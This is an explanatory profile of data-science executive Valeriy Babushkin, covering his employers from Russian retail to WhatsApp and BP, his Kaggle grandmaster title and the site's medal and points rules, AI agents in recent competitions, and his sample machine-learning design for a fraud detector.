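# Valeriy Babushkin: career, Kaggle record, teaching and book

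## His career, from a Russian bank to BP

Valeriy Babushkin is a data-science executive who worked in Russian banking and retail, then at the messaging service WhatsApp, the cryptocurrency company Blockchain.com and the oil company BP. He holds the highest competition title on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given problem. He wrote *Machine Learning System Design* with the engineer Arseny Kravchenko. English-language publishers and event organisers spell his first name Valerii.

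Public information about Babushkin's career comes mostly from short biographies on the sites of publishers, event organisers and courses, and from his own interviews. The biographies broadly agree on his employers, but speakers and authors usually supply these texts themselves, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. They also give little detail about his work. Simon & Schuster's author page, *Valerii Babuskhin* (the surname is misspelled), describes him as "responsible for leading the company's data-driven initiatives" at Blockchain.com. *Valerii Babushkin*, the author page at Manning, which published his book, has the same words about BP. The phrase is too general to show what he did at either company.

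His two interviews with DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, contain more detail. The first, *ML System Design Interviews*, dates from his time as head of data science at Blockchain.com. The second, *ML System Design Playbook*, followed a year or a year and a half later, when he was about to leave the company. No reliable account of his education was found, nor any page from X5, Alibaba Russia or BP confirming his posts there.

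### What the job titles mean

In machine learning, a program learns a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. A spam filter, for example, learns the signs of junk mail from messages that people have already sorted. A company needs more than one kind of specialist for this work, because someone has to get the data to the program in a usable form and someone has to check afterwards whether the predictions helped the business. A head of data science manages these specialists, though which of them fall under the title varies a good deal between companies.

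The meaning of "data scientist" varies just as much. Babushkin told DataTalks.Club that data scientists at Facebook, Amazon and Google write SQL, the standard language for getting data out of a database, and work with metrics and dashboards. He said anyone who takes such a job expecting to do machine learning is mistaken. Machine learning engineers build the models at these companies. Facebook puts them through the same interviews as software engineers, followed by some additional rounds.

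His own titles do not follow that division, because "data science" at X5 and at Blockchain.com included machine learning as well as analysis. He described the largest team he had led as including both machine learning engineers and data analysts. A reader used to the narrow Silicon Valley meaning of the term would underrate those jobs.

Machine learning is his main area. He said he knows "a bit" about data analytics and about A/B testing, which means giving two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups and comparing the results. He had to teach himself some data engineering (building the systems that collect, move and store data) and some of what is needed to run models in live service, and he did not consider either a strength. DataTalks.Club's *Valerii Babushkin*, an undated biography, credits him with building and leading teams in data engineering among other fields. His own account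 is more informative, but the two are compatible, since a manager can run a team in a field he knows only moderately well.

### Banking and retail in Russia

He first did machine learning at a private Russian bank, where he worked on it for two years before learning the term. This is plausible, because banks were using statistical models to score loan applicants long before "machine learning" became a common job description. There is no record of the bank's name, his dates there or what he built. A DataTalks.Club biography written after he joined BP credits him with "over 15 years" of experience, which suggests a start around 2010 or a little earlier.

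There is good evidence that he worked with Yandex, the Russian search and technology company, but his title there is unclear. In the first interview he named Yandex.Market, its online shopping business, as one of three retail companies he had worked for in Russia. In the second he recalled being astonished by the quality of the documentation when he was working "at Yandex as a Yandex advisor". The DataTalks.Club biography lists Yandex among the places where he held "leadership roles". He may have held two positions at different times, or one that people have described loosely. The word "advisor" may also be a transcription error. DataTalks.Club notes that it edits its transcripts, sometimes with AI, and the same transcript has "boss factor" where he plainly meant "bus factor", the number of people a project could lose before it stalled.

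Babushkin was Senior Director of Data Science at X5 Retail Group. bne IntelliNews' *Anton Mironenkov, head of X5 Technologies* describes X5 as a leading Russian food retailer, then listed in London and Moscow, in the middle of a digital overhaul that included automated procurement, facial recognition and video analytics. In May 2019 Babushkin's team had over 50 people in four departments. By the time he left, it had more than 140, according to *AI & Data Privacy with Valerii Babushkin*, an interview published by the security company HUB Security in 2021.

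If both figures are right, the group nearly tripled under him. It was still a small part of the retailer's technical staff, since Mironenkov led some 2,500 professionals at X5 Technologies during the pandemic. Neither figure for Babushkin's team is broken down by profession, so it is unclear how many of the 140 built models and how many prepared reports or maintained data.

Babushkin's two interviews differ on the largest team he has run. In the first he said "almost 150", which is close to the X5 number, so he was probably referring to X5. In the second he mentioned leading teams of 10, 20 and 40 people and "big-ish" ones of 100 or 200, but he was listing round numbers and didn't link them to any company. The higher figure could come from Blockchain.com, where he worked between the two interviews, but he gave no headcount for it, so about 150 is the safer number.

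From X5 he went to Alibaba Russia, the Russian business of the Chinese online-shopping group, as Vice-President of Machine Learning. HUB Security says only that he "led all the initiatives with machine learning" there, and gives no team size or project names. He must have stayed only a short time, because he was still at X5 in May 2019 and had joined Facebook by November 2020. Those eighteen months also include the rest of his time at X5, when most of the growth from 50 people to 140 took place.

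### WhatsApp and the privacy team

Babushkin joined Facebook, which owns WhatsApp, in November 2020 as WhatsApp's User Data Privacy Tech Lead. He moved from retail to what he called, "to some extent", security or integrity. In technology companies, "integrity" usually means keeping fraud, spam and other abuse off a service, which may be why the DataTalks.Club biography places him in the "WhatsApp Integrity team" while he and HUB Security speak of user data privacy.

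He said he was there to found the privacy team. The biographies confirm his title but not that he founded the team. He said the team was important because Facebook had paid a fine of "like $5 billion" over user data privacy and did not want to pay another.

The $5 billion sum is correct. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019) announced on 24 July 2019 that Facebook would pay this penalty to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their personal information. The complaint centred on Facebook letting outside apps collect data about their users' friends, even when those friends had chosen stricter privacy settings. The commission alleged that many users did not know this was happening. It called the penalty the largest ever imposed on a company for violating consumers' privacy, almost 20 times the previous record worldwide.

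The settlement order binds Facebook for 20 years and requires a privacy programme that also covers WhatsApp and Instagram, although none of those charges was about WhatsApp messages. Facebook must review the privacy effects of every new or modified product before launch and record its decisions in writing. If an incident exposes the data of 500 or more users, the company must send its documentation of the incident to the commission and an independent assessor within 30 days of discovering it. Mark Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the company complies, and a false certification carries civil and criminal penalties.

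Babushkin arrived sixteen months after the announcement. A company with those duties had an obvious use for engineers who knew what data each of its services held, so his explanation is plausible. The link between his team and the order is still an inference, because he did not describe the team's daily work and the FTC's announcement does not cover how WhatsApp would organise its staff.

Babushkin told HUB Security that privacy in his job came down to keeping the bare minimum of data, because data a company does not hold cannot leak or cause it trouble. His main example was WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption. Only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys to a message, so the server that relays it cannot read it. Each message also has its own key, and he argued that an attacker would find it much easier to break into somebody's phone than to break the encryption.

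The principle is harder to follow in machine learning, which needs examples to learn from, and Babushkin named two lines of research that try to ease the conflict. In federated learning, the data stays on each device, which does its own computation and sends only a small output to a central system to be combined with the others. Differential privacy addresses a different problem, which is that people may be able to recover training data from a finished model. As he remembered it, GPT-3, a text-generating model from OpenAI, had memorised some of its training text, and people could extract it. The method guards against this by adding controlled random noise, so that the result depends very little on any one person's record.

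He did not treat data minimisation as absolute. Asked about genetic data and cancer research, he accepted that hardly anything is more sensitive than medical data, but thought privacy regulations should change because the potential benefit was immense. His rule also works best for the content of messages. A messaging service has to keep some information about its users, such as their phone numbers, and decide who may use it and for how long, which is a part of the job he did not describe.

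At WhatsApp he also moved from running a large department to a senior engineering role. Audible's listing for a podcast episode (2025) describes him as a "former Meta E7". E7 is two grades above senior engineer, which he told DataTalks.Club is level five at Facebook. According to the listing, he also discusses why he moved between leadership and individual contributor (IC) roles, where standing comes from technical work rather than managing staff. Babushkin also said that he had designed and built systems for billions of users and hundreds of billions of events a day. He gave no details of the systems and did not name the company, but said it was not hard to guess.

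He said he "joined Facebook and left Meta". The company changed its name in late October 2021, so he stayed for at least eleven months.

### Everything to do with data at Blockchain.com

Blockchain.com, founded in 2011, is very old for a cryptocurrency company. According to Babushkin, it grew out of a disagreement between two friends working on Coinbase, now a large cryptocurrency exchange, over who should hold the customers' money. One wanted the company to hold it, while the other wanted a "non-custodial" wallet that only the customer can access, and went on to found Blockchain.com. The company started with the wallet, later added tools for analysing blockchain transactions, and then added an exchange and trading. He called it a classic business for non-traditional assets.

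He thought "head of data science" was a terrible title for his job at Blockchain.com because it is so broad. The job covered data engineering, machine learning, the engineering needed to deploy models and keep them running, business intelligence (the reports and dashboards that managers use), and data, product and business analytics. He admitted that he saw almost no difference between product analytics and data analytics, and said the people he had asked could not explain it either. When his host suggested that he was the head of data, he agreed "to some extent", since his work ranged from infrastructure to finished charts.

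The breadth of the post is less odd than its title, because charts and models depend on the same stored data. Blockchain.com had put all of that work under one person, while Facebook would have divided it among several professions. Babushkin was managing again after his engineering post at WhatsApp. Hiring was a large part of the job, and he conducted 30 to 40 interviews a week.

Sources differ on his title. The first interview and DataTalks.Club's event page *Common mistakes in Machine Learning system development* give "head of data science", while the second interview and Simon & Schuster give "VP of Data Science". The order of the interviews suggests that he began as head and later became vice-president, but no source reports a promotion, and some companies use the two titles for the same job.

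### BP

In the second interview Babushkin said that he would soon join a new company, which he would not yet name, in a significant change of industry. BP fits that description and is the next employer in every later biography. He must have joined between late 2022 and the autumn of 2024. The earlier limit follows from the gap between the two interviews. The later one comes from Maven's page for *The Essentials of Machine Learning System Design*, an online course he taught with Kravchenko. The page already lists him at BP, and the course ran on weekends from 5 October to 8 December, dates that fall on a Saturday and a Sunday in 2024.

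That page also lists Wargaming, a video-game company, among previous employers, but the list covers both teachers. None of the biographies of Babushkin alone mentions it, so the evidence is too weak to include it in his record.

Sources give three different titles for him at BP. The Maven page lists him as "Senior Principal" beside his name and "Head of Data, Analytics, and AI" in the text below. Manning's *about the authors*, in the book published in January 2025, also uses Senior Principal. A month later Audible listed him as Senior Director, and the undated DataTalks.Club biography gives the fuller title Senior Director of Data, Analytics, and AI.

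Timing probably explains some of the disagreement over his title. Publishers prepare a book's text months before it appears, so he may have become Senior Director around the turn of 2025, too late for Manning to change the page. Senior Principal may also have been his grade and Head his function. In many companies a "principal" is a senior specialist and a "director" is a manager, so the change to Senior Director may have been another move of the kind he discussed on the podcast, but BP's grading may work differently.

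As "Head" at BP, Babushkin more likely led data work for part of the business than for the whole company. London Tech Week's *Harsha Tharkabhushanam*, an undated speaker page, lists a different person as BP's global head of data science and AI. In the fullest description of Babushkin's duties, from DataTalks.Club, he leads global initiatives across trading, shipping and customer products. How many people report to him and what they have built is not public.

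The latest dated source for the BP post is the Audible listing of 17 February 2025. An undated DataTalks.Club page describes him as a current Senior Director, but no more recent source confirms that he held the job in late 2026.

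## Kaggle competitions and the grandmaster title

Babushkin's Kaggle title is better evidence than the job titles in his biographies because Kaggle awards it under a published rule for results it scores against answers hidden from competitors.

Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded Kaggle in 2010, and Google bought it in 2017 (Bönisch and Losaria, *Kaggle Chronicles*, 2025). The site began with competitions and later added courses, shared code and public data sets. It had a million registered users in June 2017 and 13.3 million in May 2023.

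### How a competition works

A company or research group that brings a problem to Kaggle splits its data in two, as Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks* describes. Competitors build their models with the training set, which includes the right answers, or labels. The test set contains the same kind of information without the labels. In a contest to predict which customers will leave a phone company, the training set would list past customers and whether each one left, while the test set would list other customers but not whether they left. The host also chooses the metric, the formula used to score predictions.

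Competitors can submit predictions throughout the competition. Soon after each submission they get a score and a place on the public leaderboard, but Kaggle calculates that score from only part of the test set. *The Kaggle Book* describes the public position as "only roughly indicative". Before the deadline, each competitor picks a few submissions, usually two, for the final evaluation. Kaggle scores these on the rest of the test set, and according to the book, this private score alone decides the ranking.

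Kaggle splits the test data because public scores can reflect luck as well as skill. Someone who submits 200 variants and keeps the one with the best public score may have picked a model that happens to suit those particular rows, and its score will drop on the others. Experienced competitors rely on their own checks. In NVIDIA's *Kaggle Grandmasters Unveil Winning Strategies for Data Science Superpowers*, Chris Deotte, who competes for the company's team, recommends first building a simple standard model and a local validation test, then trying new ideas against that test. Ruchi Bhatia of HP goes further and simulates the public and private split locally. These habits seem to be common, since Bönisch and Losaria found that Kaggle models on average hold up well on new data.

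Kaggle has also changed what people submit. In the older "upload" format, competitors run their models on their own machines and submit only the predictions. In "code" competitions, which started in 2019, Kaggle runs the competitor's program on hidden data. In *Stranded Credentials*, Yao (2026) counted 26 upload competitions and no code competitions with medals in 2016, compared with 3 upload and 24 code competitions in 2024. Any medals Babushkin had won by May 2019 almost certainly came from upload competitions. Before late 2022, medals from the two formats predicted later results about equally well, so the older format does not count against him.

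### Medals and the rule for grandmasters

Medals depend on the final ranking and on how many teams took part. *DSGym* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents at data science, lists the thresholds:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |
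| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |

In a competition with 6,000 teams, for example, the top 22 win gold, which is 10 plus 0.2% of 6,000. *MLE-World* (2026), which tests automated entries on past competitions, puts gold at roughly the top 1% in competitions with more than 1,000 teams.

*On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance* (2026) explains that Kaggle users earn medals to rise from Novice through Expert and Master to Grandmaster, and do so separately for competitions, code and data sets. Babushkin's title is for competitions, whereas a person can become a grandmaster in code without having won anything in a competition, because medals for code depend on other users' votes.

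A Competitions Grandmaster needs five gold medals, at least one of them won alone. A Master needs one gold and two more medals of silver or better, and an Expert needs any two medals. Yao took these thresholds from Kaggle's page in September 2026, checked them against the tiers users hold, and found 97.7% agreement.

The grandmaster title requires at least one of the five gold medals to be won solo. Every member of a team gets the team's medal, so without this condition a competitor could collect all five golds by joining strong teams. Henkel (2022), a grandmaster describing his own path to the title, called the solo gold "the last and most difficult requirement". He had to compete alone against rivals, most of whom had formed small teams.

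The latest dated count of grandmasters is from April 2026. Washinmura's *Matsuo Institute Data Scientist Wins Gold Medal in Kaggle Competition* (2026) reports that Yuki Okumura had become the 393rd, which put him in the top 0.2% of about 200,000 competitors. An older, undated NVIDIA profile gives 300 grandmasters among 19 million "learners", which makes the title look over a hundred times rarer. The 200,000 competitors are the fairer comparison group because the 19 million include everybody who ever signed up.

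### Babushkin's ranks and medals

In May 2019, when Babushkin was running data science at X5, a podcast presented him as a competitions master in the top 60. In February 2022, a DataTalks.Club interviewer introduced him as a Competitions Grandmaster in the top 30. If both descriptions were up to date, he earned the grandmaster title between those dates.

Sources describe Babushkin, whose Kaggle user name is venheads, as a grandmaster, but his biographies do not list his competitions, his teammates or the date he earned the title. Under Kaggle's rule for the title, he must have at least five gold medals, including one he won alone. It is not known how many teams he competed against for them or what kinds of data he worked with.

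A competitor can rank in Kaggle's top 60 without being a grandmaster because rank depends on points, while the title depends on medals won over a lifetime. It is possible to collect many points without ever winning a solo gold, which the title requires. The title is also permanent, whereas a competitor's rank can change.

### Why a rank falls

Kaggle gives each competitor points for each result according to this formula, which Yao reproduces:

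points = (100,000 ÷ √team members) × rank^(−0.75) × log₁₀(1 + log₁₀(number of teams)) × e^(−t/500)

The first part reduces the points each team member gets, so a member of a team of four gets half of what a solo competitor would get for the same place. The second part makes points fall quickly with rank, so second place earns about 59% of the points for first, and tenth place about 18%. The number of teams matters less, and going from 100 teams to 10,000 raises the points by less than half.

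The last part of the formula is the decay, where t is the number of days since the competition closed. A result loses half its value about every 346 days. For example, a solo competitor's tenth-place finish among 2,000 teams is worth about 11,270 points on the closing day, 5,430 a year later and 2,620 after two years.

A competitor who stops competing falls in the rankings because other people keep adding new results. Decay alone would not change anyone's rank, since everybody's points shrink at the same rate. Babushkin made nearly the same point when his host mentioned the top 30. "I was," he answered, and explained that the score decays if you don't compete and, more importantly, if you don't win.

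He did not know his current rank, and the date of his top-30 place is not on record. Under the formula, the results that had put him in the top 60 in May 2019 had lost about 86% of their value by the time of the interview, so he needed newer ones to keep his place. According to Yao, a Kaggle profile shows a member's highest rank next to the current one, so someone introducing a member can easily cite an old peak as the current rank.

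Babushkin was not eager to return to Kaggle. "Kaggle is an addiction," he said, and it was best to stay away because you could suddenly find yourself competing again. His host had stopped after becoming a Master because it took too much time, which Babushkin called "a very, very wise choice". The exchange was partly a joke, but the points system does put people with demanding jobs at a disadvantage. A top-30 place requires several strong results every year or two, and a single competition can last three months.

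### What the title is evidence of

The title is strong evidence of skill at modelling, because winning five gold medals takes more than luck. All competitors use the same data and are scored on the same metric, and featured competitions, the most important kind, can attract several thousand teams. Even grandmasters usually finish without a medal. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020) counted 29 grandmasters in an energy-prediction contest, of whom only about a third won a medal, compared with about a tenth of novices and those one tier above. Similarly, in Yao's figures for 2023 to 2025, 32% of entrants with the highest tiers finished in the top tenth of their competition, compared with 14% of all entrants.

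Before a Kaggle competition opens, the host has already decided that the problem is worth solving, collected and labelled the examples, and chosen the metric. Nobody has to keep the winning model running afterwards or notice when customers start to behave differently. Babushkin regards the model as a small part of a working system. When he talked through a fraud detector for DataTalks.Club, he asked how many days would pass before anyone knew that a transaction was fraudulent. That question rarely comes up on Kaggle because the data already includes the labels.

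Some competitions test more than model-building. Okumura won his gold in the Deep Past Challenge, which involved translating Akkadian, an ancient Mesopotamian language, into English. The organisers supplied very little training text, and much of the material came from error-filled scans. The Substack writer jovyan concluded in *Deep Past Challenge* that careful data preparation, rather than clever models, had set the best teams apart. Babushkin may have won medals in similar competitions, but there is no way to tell without a list of his medals.

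The age of Babushkin's medals also limits what they show. Yao found that competitors with one medal less than a year old finished 10 to 12 percentile points higher than those with none, while older medals did very little to predict how a competitor would finish. The study does not establish why, but people may lose skill or interest, or the tools may change. Babushkin's title is therefore good evidence of what he could do around 2019 to 2022 but weak evidence of how he would place today. Yao measured only later results on Kaggle, so the study does not show a similar decline in his value to an employer.

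### AI agents in competitions

Competitors now leave much of the work to AI agents, programs that write code, run it and act on the results. According to NVIDIA, in March 2026 three agents generated over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments for a team that won a competition to predict which customers would leave a telecoms company. The agents used GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 (Coleman, 2026, *LLM Agents Help Win Kaggle Competition with 600K Lines of Code*). The winning entry combined 150 models in four levels, with each level learning from the predictions of the one below.

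This was a Playground competition, not a featured one. NVIDIA also has an interest in the story because it sells the chips for such work. Still, 850 experiments is far more than most people could code by hand in a month. Agents take over trying one variation after another, which used to take the most time in a competition.

AI agents have also done well in a larger contest. In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, Lukyanenko describes a three-month competition on the geology of oil and gas wells. He decided what to try, often after using ChatGPT to search for papers, and the agents wrote essentially all of his code and did most of the debugging and testing. His team came 93rd of more than 6,000, well within the silver range but about 70 places short of gold. Lukyanenko adds in the post's full title that the agents also failed him.

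Agents working without a person in charge get uneven results. *MLE-World* compared automated entries with the human leaderboards of 17 past competitions. The entries reached gold in five competitions and earned no medal in nine. More than half of the golds came from one contest with only 50 teams, where a top-five place was enough. The paper tested particular methods rather than the best that agents can now do, so its results are better evidence of how much the choice of competition matters than of the limits of what agents can achieve.

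Kaggle does not prohibit AI assistance, so a new medal may be weaker evidence of a competitor's skill. Yao found that recent medals kept most of their predictive value between 2023 and 2025, although the tiers explained about a fifth less of the difference between competitors than before. Those data end before the March 2026 win, so they don't show the effect of the newest agents. This doubt does not apply to Babushkin's title, which he already held in February 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

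## Teaching, and how he would design a fraud detector

DataTalks.Club's undated biography describes Babushkin as a "university lecturer" at the Higher School of Economics, a university in Moscow, and at the National Bank of Kazakhstan, but doesn't say when or what he taught. The National Bank is the country's central bank, not a university, so he may have taught its staff or given a single guest lecture there. No page from either institution turned up to confirm the teaching, and the short biography from his publisher, Manning, doesn't mention any.

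His talks and courses are better documented, because the organisers advertised them. While he was at Blockchain.com, DataTalks.Club announced a talk by him on common mistakes in developing machine learning systems. The course he taught with Kravchenko on Maven in autumn 2024 grew out of an idea he had described to DataTalks.Club in February 2022. He said then that he had not seen a credible course on machine learning design and had thought of making one. But he had decided to start with ordinary software system design, which has a larger audience and is easier to sell.

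Some of his teaching is in Russian. He said he had done his "fair share" of YouTube videos that work through design problems, and he has a Russian-language Telegram channel, cryptovalerii. The best English example of how he explains things is the February 2022 interview, in which he designed a fraud detector aloud in about five minutes.

### The machine learning system design interview

The fraud detector was a sample answer for a job interview. In a machine learning system design interview, the candidate is given a broad problem and has 45 minutes to explain how they would build a system to solve it. Babushkin described it as almost a monologue, delivered under pressure to a silent interviewer. The length is typical. AlgoMaster's *ML System Design Interview Framework*, a commercial preparation guide updated in June 2026, gives 45 to 60 minutes.

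Large technology companies use the interview to decide how senior a candidate is. At Facebook it is usually for people at level five, the senior grade, and above, but candidates on the border between four and five also take it because the company doesn't yet know their level. Babushkin thought that if they were placed at four, this interview was probably the reason. A candidate could do somewhat badly in a coding interview and still go through, but this one was critical. He expected new graduates to face only coding and behavioural interviews, though he had never applied to Facebook as a graduate.

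The interview is difficult partly because few engineers ever build a system from scratch, and those who have will probably be asked about a different one. When Babushkin was the interviewer, his "favorite thing" was to look at a candidate's background and ask about something completely outside it. He found this hilarious, but he also did it because the steps are much the same in every field. He compared them to the business cases that consultants practise before advising an aircraft manufacturer they know nothing about.

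Ordinary system design is a separate interview about software. For fraud, the candidate might have to explain how to handle three billion transactions a day, covering databases, temporary storage for frequently used data, and how to split work between servers. In the machine learning interview, the candidate has to explain how the system would tell fraudulent transactions from honest ones.

### From a crystal ball to a probability

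Babushkin began with the perfect solution, a crystal ball that correctly labels every transaction as fraudulent or honest. A real model will make mistakes, so it should give a number between zero and one instead of a label. It also has to work while the transaction is going through.

He argued that the number must be a probability because a $10 fraud matters much less than a $100,000 one. Many models produce scores that only rank transactions by how suspicious they are, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that eight in ten such transactions are fraudulent. With probabilities, a company can multiply each one by the transaction amount to get the expected loss. For example, a $10 payment with a 50% chance of fraud has an expected loss of $5, while a $100,000 payment with a 1% chance has an expected loss of $1,000. The company should check the second payment first, even though it is probably legitimate.

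This only works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the payments given a 5% chance of fraud turn out to be fraudulent. Babushkin's first metric was therefore expected calibration error. To calculate it, an engineer sorts the predictions into groups, compares the average prediction in each group with the actual share of fraud, and averages the differences, with larger groups counting for more. He also suggested a weighted version but didn't explain the weights. Weighting by the amount of money would fit his argument.

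A well-calibrated fraud detector can still be useless. If 1% of all payments are fraudulent, a model that gives every payment a 1% chance of fraud is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

### Log loss and a simple first model

During training, a program adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. Babushkin wanted a loss from the family of proper scoring functions. With these, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts the true probability. He chose the most basic one, log loss. If p is the predicted probability of fraud, the loss for one transaction is:

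- −ln(p) if the transaction was fraudulent
- −ln(1 − p) if it was honest

The loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model that assigns a 1% chance of fraud to a fraudulent payment has a loss of about 4.6 on that payment, compared with 0.69 if it had assigned a 50% chance. A 1% prediction for an honest payment adds only 0.01.

If a share q of similar payments are fraudulent and the model gives each one a fraud probability p, the average log loss is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Setting its derivative to zero shows that the loss is lowest at p = q, which makes log loss proper. The absolute difference between prediction and outcome is not proper. When q is below one half, its average is lowest at p = 0, so training would push the model to predict zero risk for a payment whose true risk is 30%.

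For the first model, Babushkin proposed "linear regression", but his choice of log loss points to logistic regression. Linear regression multiplies each feature, such as the amount or the age of the account, by a weight and adds up the results. The total can be below zero or above one, so it can't always be read as a probability, and log loss is undefined for such values. Logistic regression converts the same total, z, into a number between zero and one using the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), and its standard training method minimises log loss. Babushkin was probably speaking loosely, since people often call both methods linear models, and he did not object when his host mentioned "linear regression or logistic regression" a few minutes later.

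A simple model suits fraud detection because it is fast and engineers can keep updating it as new data arrives. Fraud is committed by people, and Babushkin called people creative and "notorious for being very adaptive", so a pattern that works today may suddenly change.

A simple model adds up the features separately, so it can miss suspicious combinations. For example, a large payment from a new account is suspicious, even though large payments and new accounts may each be normal. Babushkin suggested a second-degree polynomial, which adds the square of each feature and the product of every pair. With 100 features, that makes 5,050 extra terms. He thought this would be practical with "trillions of data points", because even rare combinations would then appear often enough to learn from. A company with three billion transactions a day would need about a year to collect one trillion, so his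 solution is for very large companies. A smaller one would have to choose a few pairs by hand or use a different model.

Features can also cause data leakage, when a model learns from information it won't have when it makes a prediction. Audible's summary of his 2025 podcast episode lists leakage among the pitfalls he discussed. If a fraud detector used the number of complaints about an account, and that number included complaints made after the fraud, the model would look excellent in testing but fail on live payments.

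### Labels that arrive late

The model learns from past transactions that someone has labelled as fraudulent or honest, and Babushkin spent some time on where these labels come from. A company rarely knows at once that a payment was fraudulent, and may find out after a day, three days or thirty days. He said that whether labels arrive within minutes or months "affects everything".

Late labels weaken his plan to keep retraining the model. If customers take a month to report fraud, even a model updated every hour learns mostly from last month's fraud. Recent data is also misleading, because frauds that nobody has reported yet look like honest payments. The engineers can wait for the labels and train on older data, or use the recent data and accept that some of its labels are wrong.

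Babushkin also asked whether the labels were certain. He assumed for the moment that they were and promised to return to the problem, but he never did in the fraud example. This would be a serious omission in a real system, because some customers dispute payments they made themselves and others never notice a theft. If the detector blocks payments, the company may also never learn whether a blocked payment was legitimate. The assumption was reasonable for a five-minute sketch, and he stated it openly, as he advises candidates to do.

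### His case against precision

Engineers often judge a fraud detector by recall, the share of frauds it catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are right. Babushkin kept recall but said to "forget about precision", because precision changes with how common fraud is, even if the model stays the same. After some hesitation, he replaced it with specificity, the share of honest payments the detector lets through.

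This invented example shows what he meant. A detector checks a million payments, catches 80% of frauds and passes 99% of honest payments. The two columns differ only in the share of fraud.

| | 1% of payments are fraudulent | 0.1% of payments are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Frauds caught | 8,000 | 800 |
| Honest payments flagged | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| All alarms | 17,900 | 10,790 |
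| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 99% | 99% |
| Precision | 45% | 7% |

Babushkin was right that precision is a poor way to compare a model's quality between two months with different fraud rates. Precision can drop from 45% to 7% because fraud became rarer, and someone who saw that drop might think the model had broken.

But the fall in precision also reflects a real increase in the work needed to find each fraud. In the first column, the detector flags about 1.2 honest payments for every fraud it catches, and in the second about 12.5. If an employee needs five minutes to check each alarm, finding one fraud takes about 11 minutes in the first case and 67 in the second. Even with a specificity of 99%, almost 10,000 honest customers have a payment delayed or refused in each case. A company needs to know this to decide whether its detector is worth running, so it should use precision for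 that decision even if it judges the model by other measures.

Calibration error, his preferred metric, has the same weakness he saw in precision. Suppose the model gives a payment a 50% chance of fraud when 1% of all payments are fraudulent. If that share falls to 0.1% and frauds otherwise look the same, the right probability for the payment is only about 9%. A model that still gives 50% is now badly calibrated, even though it hasn't changed. By his own reasoning, an engineer should forget about calibration error too. Keeping both metrics is more sensible, as is checking how common fraud is before concluding that the model is at fault.

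Recall and specificity stay constant only while frauds and honest payments keep looking the same. If thieves find a new method, recall can fall even if the amount of fraud stays the same.

Babushkin's design offers a way to limit the harm to honest customers. He mentioned setting thresholds on expected fraud, so that the company acts only when the probability of fraud multiplied by the payment amount exceeds a chosen sum. If that sum covers the cost of checking a payment and annoying a customer, the rule accounts for false alarms directly. But it relies on calibrated probabilities, so it would stop far too many payments just after fraud became rarer.

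### Testing and monitoring

Good results on stored data do not prove that a new model will work better in practice, so Babushkin would run an A/B test, with the old model handling some payments and the new model the rest. He asked how long the test should last but didn't give a figure. The wait for results has to include the delay in the labels. If fraud takes 30 days to come to light, a two-week test needs about six weeks to produce a result.

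The test can mislead if the two groups affect each other, which he explained with an example from online advertising. A platform that wants more revenue could train its model on clicks, but this encourages clickbait, and advertisers want sales. Sales are a better target, but they are rarer than clicks, so the model has less to learn from. The platform might combine the two and test the new model on 5% of its traffic. Even if revenue rises there, advertisers may only have moved money from the other 95%, and the gain would disappear once the new model handled all the traffic. Fraud tests could have a similar problem, because a thief stopped by the new model may try an account that the old one protects.

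Babushkin gave the advertising example while explaining that the first step in a real project is deciding what the company wants to achieve. A team often can't train a model directly on that goal and has to use a substitute, such as clicks. He warned that once a metric becomes the goal, it usually stops being a good metric. He also recommended asking whether the project needs machine learning at all, since "maybe we can be lucky" and avoid it.

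Engineers still have to monitor the system after launch. The features may change, for example when a company enters a country where people make larger payments. Fraud may become more common, or the model may break and produce nonsense. Babushkin would watch the features, the share of fraud and the model's performance, and keep a fallback ready. Babushkin, who had conducted at least several hundred interviews, guessed that candidates who mention these problems would be ahead of 95–99% of the others.

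### How much the algorithm matters

A listener asked how much of a machine learning system consists of algorithms, and Babushkin answered 1–5%. He gave the example of an engineer who has worked at a company for two years and spent a "humongous" two weeks finding the best algorithm, loss function and metrics. Two weeks is about 2% of two years, within his range. The figure is a practitioner's judgement, and he didn't specify whether he meant working time, lines of code or the number of parts.

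He considered features and labels much more important than the model. With good features and sensible labels, a better model is a secondary improvement, but even the best model cannot make up for poor features and wrong labels. This is convincing for fraud, where even an advanced model learns the wrong lesson from a mislabelled payment.

His other argument is weaker. He described an image-recognition model with 175 layers and pointed out that the last step is often a simple linear classifier. Everything before it only turns the image into features for that classifier, so he concluded that features matter most. But the model creates those features itself, and a better design can produce better ones, so his example also shows how much the model can matter for images. His claim fits fraud detection better, because engineers there choose many of the features themselves.

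### His advice to candidates

Babushkin advises candidates to state assumptions instead of asking open questions. A candidate designing the fraud detector could say they assume labels arrive within a day and ask whether the interviewer agrees. This keeps the answer moving and lets the candidate choose a manageable version of the problem, while still allowing the interviewer to object.

He would then quickly sketch the whole system, starting from a baseline, and go through it again in more detail. After the first pass, the candidate can ask which part the interviewer wants to hear more about. DataTalks.Club's *ML System Design Interview*, a preparation guide, recommends a similar order, but it draws on Babushkin's interview, so it is not independent support.

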